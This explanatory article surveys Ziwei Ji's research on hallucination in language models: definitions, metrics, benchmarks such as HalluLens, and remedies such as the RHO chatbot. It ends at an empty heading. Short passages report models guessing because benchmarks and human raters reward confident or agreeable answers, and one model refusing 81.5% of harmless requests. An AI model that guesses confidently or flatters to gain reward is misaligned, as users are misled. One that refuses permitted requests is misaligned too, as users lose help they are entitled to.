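# Ziwei Ji's research on hallucination in language generation

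## Who is Ziwei Ji, and what does her survey call a hallucination?

Ziwei Ji researches natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Most of her work concerns hallucination, which is text from a language model that reads fluently but is nonsensical or departs from the material it should be based on. As a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), she was lead author of her most cited paper, the review *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

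### Career

Ji studied electronic science and technology at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan from 2015 to 2019. Her first publications, from those years, are about the flow of ions through nanopores. She then moved to HKUST for a PhD in electronic and computer engineering under Pascale Fung (2019–2025, according to her personal page). Her early papers there cover question generation, the detection of fake news about COVID-19 and a system that writes film scripts. From 2022 she worked mainly on hallucination. In July 2023 she began an internship at the Shanghai AI Lab, where, according to her CV from that time, her task was to evaluate and mitigate hallucination in large language models. She later interned at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, which led to two papers, *HalluLens* by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), on which she is second author, and *Calibrating Verbal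 Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* by Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), on which she is joint first author.

HKUST announced her doctoral event under the title *Why do Machines Make up Stuff? Hallucination in LLMs*. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) still listed HKUST as her affiliation. That paper is about training web-browsing agents inside a simulated web. It is part of her newer co-authored work on world models, which predict how an environment changes when an agent acts. The ACL Anthology's *Ziwei Ji* page also lists a 2025 paper on the human values that language models express in 25 languages. She is not the Ziwei Ji who works on optimization theory.

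### The survey

Natural language generation is the production of text by machine, including summaries, translations, chatbot replies, answers to questions, and match reports written from a table of scores. By 2022 each of these tasks had its own literature on hallucination, but the existing reviews covered only summarization or translation. Ji and nine co-authors, all at HKUST's Center for Artificial Intelligence Research, reviewed these literatures together so that people working on one task could use concepts, measures and remedies from another.

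They posted the first version in February 2022. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted the paper that November and published it in 2023. The early version had two parts. The first covered the causes of hallucination, ways to measure it and ways to reduce it, and the second covered five tasks in turn. Ji and her coauthors later added a chapter on systems that write about images, and a third part on large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They updated that part in January 2024.

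Citations of the survey grew quickly. Ji's CV from her time in Shanghai lists 954, and a 2024 entry on her personal page lists more than 2,100, nearly half of the more than 4,690 citations for all her work.

### A definition without the word "true"

Early researchers in neural text generation worried about a different fault, called degeneration, in which a model trained to maximise the likelihood of its output can produce bland, incoherent or repetitive text. They also noticed fluent output that did not match the input, and they borrowed the word "hallucination" from psychology to describe it. Ji and colleagues quote Blom's clinical definition of a hallucination as a percept that a waking person has without an appropriate stimulus from the outside world. They think the analogy is fair because hallucinated text seems to rest on some real context, although a reader would struggle to find it.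 At a glance, such text looks no different from text that is based on real context.

Ji and her co-authors define a hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The source is whatever the output should be based on, such as the article that a model has to summarize. The definition does not depend on whether the content is true.

The survey's main example is a summary of a news passage. According to the passage, the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, but scientists think one is unlikely to be ready within the year. Suppose a model generates a summary in which the FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. This contradicts the passage, because the approval was for the Ebola vaccine. Ji and colleagues call output that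 contradicts its source an *intrinsic* hallucination.

Suppose instead the model writes that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The passage mentions trials but no country, so the sentence is an *extrinsic* hallucination, meaning output that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

An extrinsic hallucination may well be true, so someone has to look it up to know whether it is an error. Ji and her coauthors grant that such additions can help, because a model that recalls correct background knowledge writes a more informative summary. They also report that most researchers treat these additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

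Ji and colleagues took this pair of terms from earlier work, in particular a study of summarization by Maynez and colleagues, and applied it to dialogue, question answering, reports from data, and images. Their survey gave one vocabulary to tasks that had been using several. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) nonetheless describes the distinction as one that Ji and colleagues originally formulated.

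Ji and colleagues also adopt the distinction that Maynez and colleagues draw between faithfulness and factuality. *Faithfulness* is consistency with the given source, and so the opposite of hallucination. *Factuality* is agreement with the facts of the world. Earlier work had not always separated the two. Dong and colleagues, for instance, had used the source document as the standard of fact, which makes the two measures coincide.

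The separation can produce results that look perverse. If the news passage had given the wrong year for the Ebola approval, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false, while one that gave the right year would count as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicted the source, even if everything in it was correct. This rule is reasonable for a summarizer, whose readers want to know what the article contains, but much less clearly desirable for a system that answers medical questions.

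### What counts as the source, task by task

So how a sentence is classified depends on the source, which changes with the task. Researchers' tolerance for unsupported content also changes with the task.

In summarization, the source is the text to be summarized. In data-to-text generation, it is non-linguistic data such as a table, a set of database records or a knowledge graph (a network of facts that link named things). Both fields tolerate very little hallucination. In one of the survey's examples, about basketball reports, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the model writes "18-4", an intrinsic hallucination. The model also writes that Houston has won six of its last seven games, which is an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the table confirms or contradicts it. Ji and her co-authors note that errors with numbers are frequent in this task and that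 the automatic measures of the time gave numbers no special treatment.

The standard is looser in dialogue, where the source is the conversation so far plus any outside knowledge the designers supply. A good chatbot should be engaging as well as faithful, which it can't be if it only repeats what has already been said. Ji and colleagues therefore accept some hallucination in casual chat, as long as it involves no severe factual problem. Less is acceptable in a hotel-booking system. If its record lists the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced, a reply that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the record. A reply that places it in San Diego, when the record gives no city, adds something the user cannot check. A dialogue system can also contradict its own earlier words, a kind of source the other tasks lack. If a chatbot gives one name when a user asks "What is your name?" and another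 when asked "May I ask your name?", Ji and colleagues are willing to treat the inconsistency as an intrinsic hallucination.

Hallucination in question answering had no standard definition when Ji and colleagues wrote their survey. A question-answering system usually retrieves several documents and composes an answer from them, and the documents may repeat or contradict one another, so it is unclear what faithfulness to "the source" would mean. In their comparison of tasks, Ji and colleagues suggest that researchers on question answering mostly treat world knowledge as the source, and hence mostly study intrinsic hallucination. That follows from the definitions, because a source containing everything anyone knows would support or contradict all but a few claims. In their worked examples, though, they use a narrower source, Wikipedia pages. One model describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average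 as an index of 30 stock indexes. The Wikipedia page describes it as an index of 30 companies, so the answer is an intrinsic hallucination by that standard.

Translation fits the survey's intrinsic and extrinsic categories worst. Ji and her coauthors define these categories by faithfulness and state in their opening comparison of tasks that they do not apply to translation. Their translation chapter still uses them, following Zhou and colleagues, for consistency. In its example, a Chinese sentence about Mike going to the bookstore on Thursday becomes a sentence about Jerry not going (intrinsic) or about Mike going happily with a friend (extrinsic). But most translation researchers use "hallucination" only for output that is completely disconnected from the source. The survey includes an example from Raunak and colleagues, in which a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls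 is translated into English as a declaration that blood alone moves the wheel of history. Ji and her coauthors left it to future work to determine how far a translation must stray from its source before a mistake counts as a hallucination.

In image captioning, which they added later, the source is the picture. A caption that describes a mirror on top of a chest of drawers when the picture shows no mirror there contains an intrinsic object hallucination. A caption that mentions letters inside the closed drawers contains an extrinsic one.

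Because of this variety, hallucination rates can't be compared across tasks. A chatbot's rate and a translation engine's rate may be counts of quite different things.

### The 2024 revision

Most of these tasks assumed that the model was given a source text. Users of large language models such as ChatGPT often supply only a question or an instruction, and the model answers from what it learned in training, so there is no provided source for the answer to be unfaithful to.

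In their January 2024 update to the survey, Ji and colleagues widen the definition. For large language models, hallucination includes deviating from the input or from world knowledge, and the "fact" used to judge an output now covers both. They connect the change to how broad the models' training data is and how many tasks a single model performs. They add that hallucination in these models tends to be extrinsic.

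This is a sensible response to how people use chatbots, but it partly blurs the distinction that Ji and her co-authors had deliberately drawn between faithfulness and factuality, at least for the systems that most people now use. In the 2022 scheme, an extrinsic hallucination was a claim that the source could neither confirm nor contradict, and it might be true. In the 2024 passage, they describe the extrinsic type as involving "unfaithful or nonsensical facts", which sounds much more like falsehood.

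*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* recounts two differing views from other researchers. Huang and colleagues proposed factuality and faithfulness as the new main division, while Augenstein and colleagues argued that hallucination and factuality are distinct concepts and should remain so. Ji also separated the two a year later, in work with Bang and colleagues that took the model's training data as the source for extrinsic hallucination. Brunello (2026) opens a review of the subject, *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, by showing that the literature still has no single definition.

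### Why the authors treat hallucination as a safety matter

Ji and colleagues say hallucination is a concern because it makes systems perform worse and makes them unsafe in real use. They give a few concrete examples of the danger.

Two of the survey's examples are medical. A model that summarizes a patient's information form may add something that isn't in the form, and a doctor may act on it. A machine translation of the instructions for a medicine may contain an error that threatens the patient's life. The survey presents both as possibilities, not as actual incidents. Its chapter on translation gives a reason to take the second seriously. Neural translation is usually fluent even when it is wrong, so a person who doesn't know the target language well is unlikely to notice the error. The 2024 part makes a similar point about large language models, that more convincing prose makes a hallucination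 harder to identify and more likely to do harm.

The remaining case concerns privacy. Ji and colleagues cite a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that suitable prompts can make a language model reproduce personal details from its training data, including email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the text is not faithful to the source input.

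The leaked address is an unusual hallucination because it is accurate, which is also why it does harm. It counts as a hallucination only because the survey compares it with the prompt, which contained no address. *HalluLens*, a later paper by Ji and her co-authors, compares output with the training data instead. By that standard the address is entirely faithful, though the leak does the same harm to the person whose address it is.

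## How is hallucination measured, and against which source?

The usual automatic scores for generated text count overlapping words. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. A wrong fact barely lowers the score. If the reference reads "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" and the model writes 2021, eight of the nine words still match. A correct summary in different words could easily score lower. Ji and colleagues cite Falke and colleagues' finding that 25% of the summaries from the systems then leading on ROUGE and similar scores contained hallucinated content.

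PARENT, an early fix to word-matching metrics, scores reports that a model writes from a table by matching their words against both the table and a reference report. A simpler version uses only the table. Because both still rely on word matching, neither can account for rewording.

### Checking facts instead of words

The survey's other automatic measures use one model to check another. The easiest to understand extracts facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Suppose the source gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1963 and the model writes 1961. An extraction program turns the two sentences into (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1963) and (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961), and the objects don't match. The comparison ignores words that carry no checkable information. But if the program extracts the wrong triple, the score will be wrong too.

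A second method compares answers to questions about the generated text. One model writes question-answer pairs from that text, such as "When was Brad Pitt born?" with the answer 1961. Another model answers the same question from the source and gets 1963. The less the two sets of answers agree, the worse the hallucination score. A mistake by either model can make the score wrong.

Entailment measures skip the extraction; a classifier takes the source as a premise and estimates whether the generated text must be true, must be false or could be either. Ji and colleagues report that this handles rewording better than the other two methods. However, ready-made entailment models transferred poorly to summaries, and a verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part of it is wrong. Entailment also differs slightly from faithfulness. In the survey's example, an entailment dataset might label the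 output "Putin is U.S. president" as neutral or even entailed given the premise "Putin is president", although the source doesn't support "U.S." Some researchers therefore trained classifiers on examples labelled specifically for faithfulness.

Because none of the automatic metrics was reliable, human judgment remained one of the most common measures. People either rate an output on a scale or compare it with another text. Their ratings are hard to compare across studies because researchers asked about "faithfulness", "fidelity", "factual consistency" or "correctness", and on some of the broader questions an output also scores lower for leaving things out.

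Human checking is also slow, taking about 20 minutes per answer according to *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on which Ji is joint first author. The researchers had GPT-4 draft the annotations and people correct them, which produced about 12,000 labelled sentences in English and Chinese. Each factual sentence has a label (supported, contradictory or unverifiable) and a matching passage from a reference document where one exists.

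They also report that an English sentence is hallucinated 58.5% of the time if an earlier sentence in the same answer was, and 14.6% of the time otherwise. They conclude that hallucinations accumulate, which may be premature. The dataset mixes answers that GPT-3.5 wrote with the reference document and answers that a smaller model wrote without it, and 57% of the English sentences in the second group were hallucinated. If the calculation pools both groups, as it seems to, an earlier error may mainly indicate which model wrote the answer.

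### Objects that are not in the picture

When the source is an image, researchers can count. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, with Ji as third author, studied captions that mention objects the picture doesn't contain. They used a measure by Rohrbach and colleagues called CHAIR, which has two versions:

- CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned in the captions
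- CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

A program finds the object words in a caption, maps them to broad categories (so that "puppy" and "poodle" both become "dog") and compares them with the objects known to be in the picture. It does not check colours, actions or positions.

Roughly 10% of the captions from the leading models of 2022 contained a hallucinated object. Developers often added a training stage that rewarded a model for a high score on CIDEr, a standard measure of a caption's similarity to human captions. For one model, VinVL Base, this raised CIDEr from 129.3 to 140.4, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.0% to 10.9%. On pictures with unfamiliar objects, that share rose from 21.2% to 32.1%, while CIDEr again improved. The survey's caption about a mirror on a chest of drawers came from another model after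 this kind of training. Before the training, that model had mentioned only the drawers.

Dai and colleagues proposed a training objective to counter this. It hides every object word in a training caption, so the model has to recover the words from the picture. This cut CHAIR_s by 17.4%, from 10.9 to 9.0. Hiding a random 15% of words instead cut it by only 1.7%.

A model can improve its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects, and a similar problem arises with chatbots. Pre-training on short, simple captions also reduced hallucination, partly because the model then named fewer objects. Before this training, the model described a picture of a printer with paper in it as a pair of scissors on a piece of paper. Afterwards it wrote "A large black machine," which contains no hallucination but little information.

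### When nobody supplies a source

All of these measures need a source to check against, which chatbot users often don't supply. Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), including Ji, met this problem when they tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. They used 23 datasets but could run only 30 to 200 examples per task because OpenAI had not yet released a ChatGPT API.

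Their best-known figure, 63.41%, is an average accuracy over ten categories of reasoning, not a hallucination rate. They report finding extrinsic hallucinations often and barely any intrinsic ones, but they give examples and no counts. They also report that ChatGPT failed to answer truthfully 35.38% of the time on a sample of 66 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions.

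One smaller result shows why a new approach was needed. Human judges rated ChatGPT's replies highly in 50 dialogues with supplied background knowledge. But on FeQA, which uses question answering to measure faithfulness, ChatGPT scored 15.0, while a much older model trained for the task scored 48.0. The authors suspected that ChatGPT scored lower because its replies were longer and included knowledge from its training that wasn't supplied in the dialogue.

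Two years later, *HalluLens*, by Bang, Ji and their co-authors, redefined an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as output that is inconsistent with the input. The paper treats factuality separately.

They illustrate this with the Summer Olympics. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Games took place, and it answers Tokyo, the answer is false because Paris hosted the Games that summer. But it matches the training data, so it isn't a hallucination. If the model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the hallucination is extrinsic. If the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the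 document.

Bang and colleagues present these categories as aligned with the survey's, but the two schemes classify some of the survey's own examples differently. If a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019, the error is an intrinsic hallucination under both schemes. The survey classified the claim about clinical trials in China as extrinsic because the passage doesn't say where the COVID-19 vaccine trials had started. The new definition of intrinsic hallucination covers content that the input doesn't support as well as content that contradicts it, so the claim is intrinsic under the new scheme. If the training data doesn't mention Chinese trials either, the claim seems to be both intrinsic and extrinsic. The leaked email address is no longer a hallucination, unless the model inserts it in a task where the input is supposed to be the source,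 such as summarization.

### Should a factual error count?

Other researchers extended the definition to cover factual errors. Huang and colleagues, whose survey *HalluLens* criticizes, judge output in their factuality category against verifiable real-world facts. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier output, or established world knowledge. In one of their examples, a model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, when the right answer is Dulce of Barcelona.

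Zhang and colleagues focus on factual errors for mostly practical reasons. People now use language models for every kind of task, factual errors do more damage in use than the other two types, and most recent research on hallucination is about them. A user who believes the answer about Afonso's mother is misled whether or not some web page in the training data contained the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues also point out that training data from the web includes much fabricated and outdated material, and under the *HalluLens* definition, a model that faithfully repeats a fabrication from that data is not hallucinating.

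One reason not to count factual errors as hallucinations is that facts change and are sometimes disputed, whereas a model's training data is a fixed standard of comparison. The remedies also differ. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge, but correcting an outdated fact requires new information. Bang and colleagues want separate tests so that developers can tell which problem they have. By this reasoning, TruthfulQA doesn't measure hallucination, because its questions target falsehoods that people often repeat and that models therefore learn. The 35.38% from 2023 would then be a factuality result.

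Under the broader definition, Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as conflicting with fact, to keep the rule clear. They concede that this includes content that may be useful, such as an idea for a research paper.

The *HalluLens* distinction is useful to a developer who can search the training data, but a user, who can't search it, mainly needs to know whether the answer is true. It is harder to say whether anyone outside the developer can measure the difference.

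### Three tests and a trade-off

Bang and colleagues built three tests of extrinsic hallucination and ran them on 13 models. A program generates fresh questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train on them, even by accident.

*PreciseWikiQA* has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes each question from a section of a Wikipedia page and then, in a separate step, the answer. The pages come in equal numbers from ten levels of prominence, because models have learned less about obscure subjects. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, judges whether the tested model refused and, if not, whether it was right. In the authors' checks, Llama was about 96% accurate on both judgments.

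*LongWiki* has 250 questions that need answers of at least a paragraph. A model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to 32, so a tested model can't do well by writing very little. GPT-4o scored highest, with 71% of its claims supported.

The questions in *NonExistentRefusal* are about invented things, such as a species whose name combines parts of real species' names or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, so the right response is to decline. Llama-3.1-405B treated the invented thing as real in 6.9% of cases, GPT-4o in 42.3% and Mistral-7B in 86.4%.

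The results for PreciseWikiQA show why a single hallucination rate isn't enough. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 43.28% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 11.61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.03% | 37.30% | 30.08% | 17.89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.84% | 40.15% |

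GPT-4o gave more correct answers. Llama-3.1-405B made about a quarter as many errors, mostly by not answering. On these figures, Llama is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely true for drug doses, but perhaps not for trivia questions. A ranking by correct answers alone would put GPT-4o first however harmful errors were, which is relevant to the argument in the next section that tests reward guessing.

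The two 70B models show the trade-off more clearly because they are the same size and from the same developer. The later version refused far less and answered an extra 32% of the questions. Correct answers rose by about 10 percentage points and wrong answers by 22.

All of this relies on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia and treat disagreement with a Wikipedia page as inconsistency with the training data. This is a reasonable assumption, but it doesn't fit their definition very well, because they hold that an answer isn't a hallucination if *any* part of the training data supports it. The test would therefore count a wrong birth year that the model learned from a fan site as a hallucination, even though their definition wouldn't.

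In practice, PreciseWikiQA measures something close to factual accuracy on subjects that the model's training data probably covered. Bang and colleagues found that SimpleQA, a factuality test, ranked models similarly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses their tests but describes the source more carefully, as knowledge *expected* to be in a model's training data. NonExistentRefusal largely avoids this problem, because no document should support claims about a bookstore that someone has just invented.

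### Rates in 2026

The models in that table are now old, and newer results are hard to compare with the originals because of small changes in method. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), for instance, reruns the *HalluLens* tests with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge instead of Llama. Refusals also complicate comparison. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of references to software packages that don't exist, reports two rates: the share of all responses that contain an invented package, which refusals lower, and the share of package names that are invented, which refusals don't affect. The choice of rate matters because refusal rates in that study ranged from 1.3% to 31.5%.

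*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a PreciseWikiQA result from October 2026. The two new models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, attempted more than eight in ten questions and hallucinated on roughly six to seven in ten. Those rates are shares of all questions, so they are comparable to GPT-4o's 43%, not its 45%. Newer models therefore don't always do better on this test. A general tendency to refuse requests didn't help either. After alignment training, the smaller model refused 81.5% of a set of mostly harmless requests that look unsafe, yet it still rarely declined questions it couldn't answer correctly.

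The strongest commercial models have improved. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models against a fully specified artificial world, which removes any doubt about the source. On its hardest tasks, GPT-4o hallucinated 31.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%. *HalluHard* (2026) is a harder test that uses multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 71.8% on this test, and the later GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, had a rate of 53.8%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it.

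The remaining hallucinations are mostly errors of knowledge rather than unfaithfulness to a text. Earlier results collected by Bang and colleagues already showed this pattern. GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of news summaries in an outside ranking and in 45.15% of its attempts at PreciseWikiQA. *HalluScore* (2026) measures both kinds of error on a single question-answering test. GPT-5, the best model on that test, had a factual hallucination rate of 25.15% and a faithfulness hallucination rate of 0.73%.

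## What causes hallucination, and do grounding and self-checking reduce it?

In their survey, Ji and colleagues look for the causes of hallucination in a model's training data and in how it learns and generates text.

The data problem is easiest to see in WIKIBIO, a dataset for training models to write short biographies. It uses the infobox of a Wikipedia page (the panel of facts beside the article) as the source and the article's first sentence as the text to learn. Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of those sentences contain information that isn't in the infobox, so a model that learns well from WIKIBIO learns to add details its source doesn't support. Careless pairing caused the mismatch here, but the task itself can also cause one, since good small talk often includes facts that aren't in the source. Duplicates are a separate problem, because a model tends to repeat from memory any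 passage that occurs many times in its training data.

Parikh and colleagues found that models still hallucinated even when the dataset had very little mismatch. Most of the systems in the survey have an encoder, which turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The encoder may learn false associations, and the decoder may use the wrong part of the input and mix up two similar people or things. Dziri and colleagues also found more hallucination when the decoder picks at random among the most likely next tokens, a common way to make text more varied.

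Another cause is a mismatch between training and use, called exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use it continues from its own text, mistakes included, so errors can build up as the text gets longer. This would explain the accumulation of hallucinations reported in *ANAH*, if that result isn't an artefact of pooling two kinds of answers.

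The last cause in the survey is parametric knowledge, what a model stored in its weights during training. Longpre and colleagues found that large models rely on it more than on the input. A summarizer that learned a different year for the Ebola approval may write that year instead of the one in the article.

### Why models guess

These causes mostly explain why a model departs from a source, and less about why a chatbot makes errors when it answers from memory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example of the latter. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

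They first show that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, would produce errors even if that text contained none. Their proof starts with an easier task than writing, which is to sort valid statements from invalid ones in a set where half are true statements from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can do this if a statement is accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejected otherwise. Let *a* be the share of errors that this rule wrongly accepts and *b* the share of true text that it wrongly rejects.

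Each wrongly accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model gives these errors a combined probability of at least *a*. The wrongly rejected text makes up a share *b* of the training data. If the model's probabilities match the data overall, it must also give a total probability of about *b* to statements below the threshold. Few of those can be true, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right, so most of that probability goes to errors too. The sorting rule's own error rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, which gives the result:

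error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the data. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise simply scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from their name. To estimate how many such facts are missing from a model's training data, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear there exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

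Models also make errors on questions that require no stored fact. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model.

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score that response below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

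Human feedback can also contribute to hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, learn from people who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored rather than add another hallucination test. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%.

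A one-point penalty would put Llama-3.1-405B ahead of GPT-4o on PreciseWikiQA, with about 20 points per 100 questions compared with about 9. However, neither model had been told about a penalty when it answered.

Kalai and colleagues make a strong case that present scoring gives models an incentive to hallucinate. Their evidence for how much hallucination this causes is weaker, because they did not train a model under the new scoring rule. They reproduce an OpenAI chart for GPT-4 which suggests that later training can do harm. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse afterwards.

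Some researchers think no change in scoring could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable "ground truth" on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. These positions are compatible if Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a failure and Kalai and colleagues do not.

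### Remedies, and a chatbot tied to a graph

Ji and colleagues group the remedies in their survey by whether they change the data or the model. Researchers can write cleaner training texts, filter out the worst source-text pairs, correct a source to match its text, or add outside information to the input. They can also redesign the encoder or decoder, make the model plan its content before writing, reward it for faithful output, or train it on a related task such as entailment. Another option is to correct the output afterwards. This needs little training data and lets researchers use the most fluent model available, but it tends to produce ungrammatical text. Many of the changes to the model make its output less varied or less fluent. Most of this work did not separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations and concentrated on the intrinsic type, because extrinsic hallucinations are harder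 to reduce.

In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined a change to the encoder with a check on the output. RHO is a chatbot that uses a knowledge graph to answer. In their main example, the graph contains the fact (X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer). A reply that names Patrick Stewart as the director is an intrinsic hallucination. If the reply adds "in 2004", that is an extrinsic hallucination, because neither the graph nor the conversation gives a date.

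Ji and colleagues thought that models struggled to combine a graph with a conversation because the two have such different forms. RHO brings them together in four steps:

1. **Linking.** A program finds words in the conversation that name something in the graph. The model reads "X-Men 2" as four tokens ("X", "-", "Men" and "2"), and the program links all four to the graph's entry for the film. It does the same for words that express relations.
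2. **Local grounding.** The model already has a vector for each token. A separate method, TransE, learns a vector for each entry and relation in the graph. RHO adds the film's graph vector to the vectors of the four tokens.
3. **Global grounding.** RHO also stores a vector for every fact in the relevant part of the graph. It weights these facts by their relevance to the token and adds the weighted sum to the token's vector.
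4. **Re-ranking.** BART, the language model inside RHO, writes several candidate replies. A second model estimates how likely each reply makes the relevant path through the graph, and RHO chooses the reply with the highest estimate. The winning reply in the example follows a path from X-Men 2 to Bryan Singer and on to *Superman Returns*, another film he directed.

The last step rests on the assumption that a reply is faithful if the second model can trace it back through the graph.

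Ji and colleagues tested RHO on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations that people wrote while following paths through a knowledge graph. They compared it mainly with Neural Path Hunter (NPH), Dziri and colleagues' method for correcting a finished reply with names from the graph. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with the human-written reply.

| System | Judged faithful by people | FeQA | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
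|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with NPH | 72.67% | 40.83 | 10.41 | 29.93 |
| BART with NPH | 75.00% | 42.41 | 15.53 | 34.99 |
| RHO without re-ranking | 80.67% | 45.96 | 20.63 | 39.51 |
| RHO | 81.67% | 47.99 | 19.11 | 38.45 |

The paper's headline figure, a 17.54% improvement, is the relative rise in FeQA over GPT-2 with NPH, the best earlier system. The absolute rise was about 7 points. The share of replies that people judged faithful rose by 9 percentage points, but 18.33% of replies still contained hallucinations, down from 27.33%. Ji and colleagues correctly describe this change as both a 12.38% relative increase in faithfulness and a 32.93% relative reduction in hallucination.

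Some of the gain came from using a better language model, so BART with NPH is a fairer comparison. RHO leads it by 6.67 points, and most of that lead was there before re-ranking. Re-ranking added one point, or three verdicts out of 300, since three people judged each of 100 replies per system. The automatic score shows a larger gain from re-ranking.

Re-ranking slightly reduced word overlap with the human replies, although RHO still scored well above its rivals on this measure. Ji and colleagues explain that the human replies contain unsupported facts, so a more faithful reply will often match them less well. In one conversation, a user asks what else Judy Davis has been in. The human reply names *The Ref*, which is in the graph, and *My Brilliant Career*, which is correct but isn't in the graph. RHO mentions only *The Ref*.

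The loss of flexibility is a more serious drawback. RHO sometimes just repeats an entry from its graph, as in the reply "The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt has genre Autobiography." It also depends on the graph being right. In one example, the graph recorded that the Minnesota Twins had drafted Todd Walker, and RHO repeated this. Ji and colleagues call the reply an intrinsic hallucination because they think the conversation shows that the entry should have read "dragged". But the reply agrees with the graph, so any error is in the graph.

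They also tried ChatGPT on 50 of these conversations. As in the evaluation by Bang and colleagues, it added facts it had not been given, such as a song by the singer Luke Bryan that was not in the graph. These additions count as extrinsic hallucinations here, but they also suggest that a large model's stored knowledge could be useful.

### Asking a model to check itself

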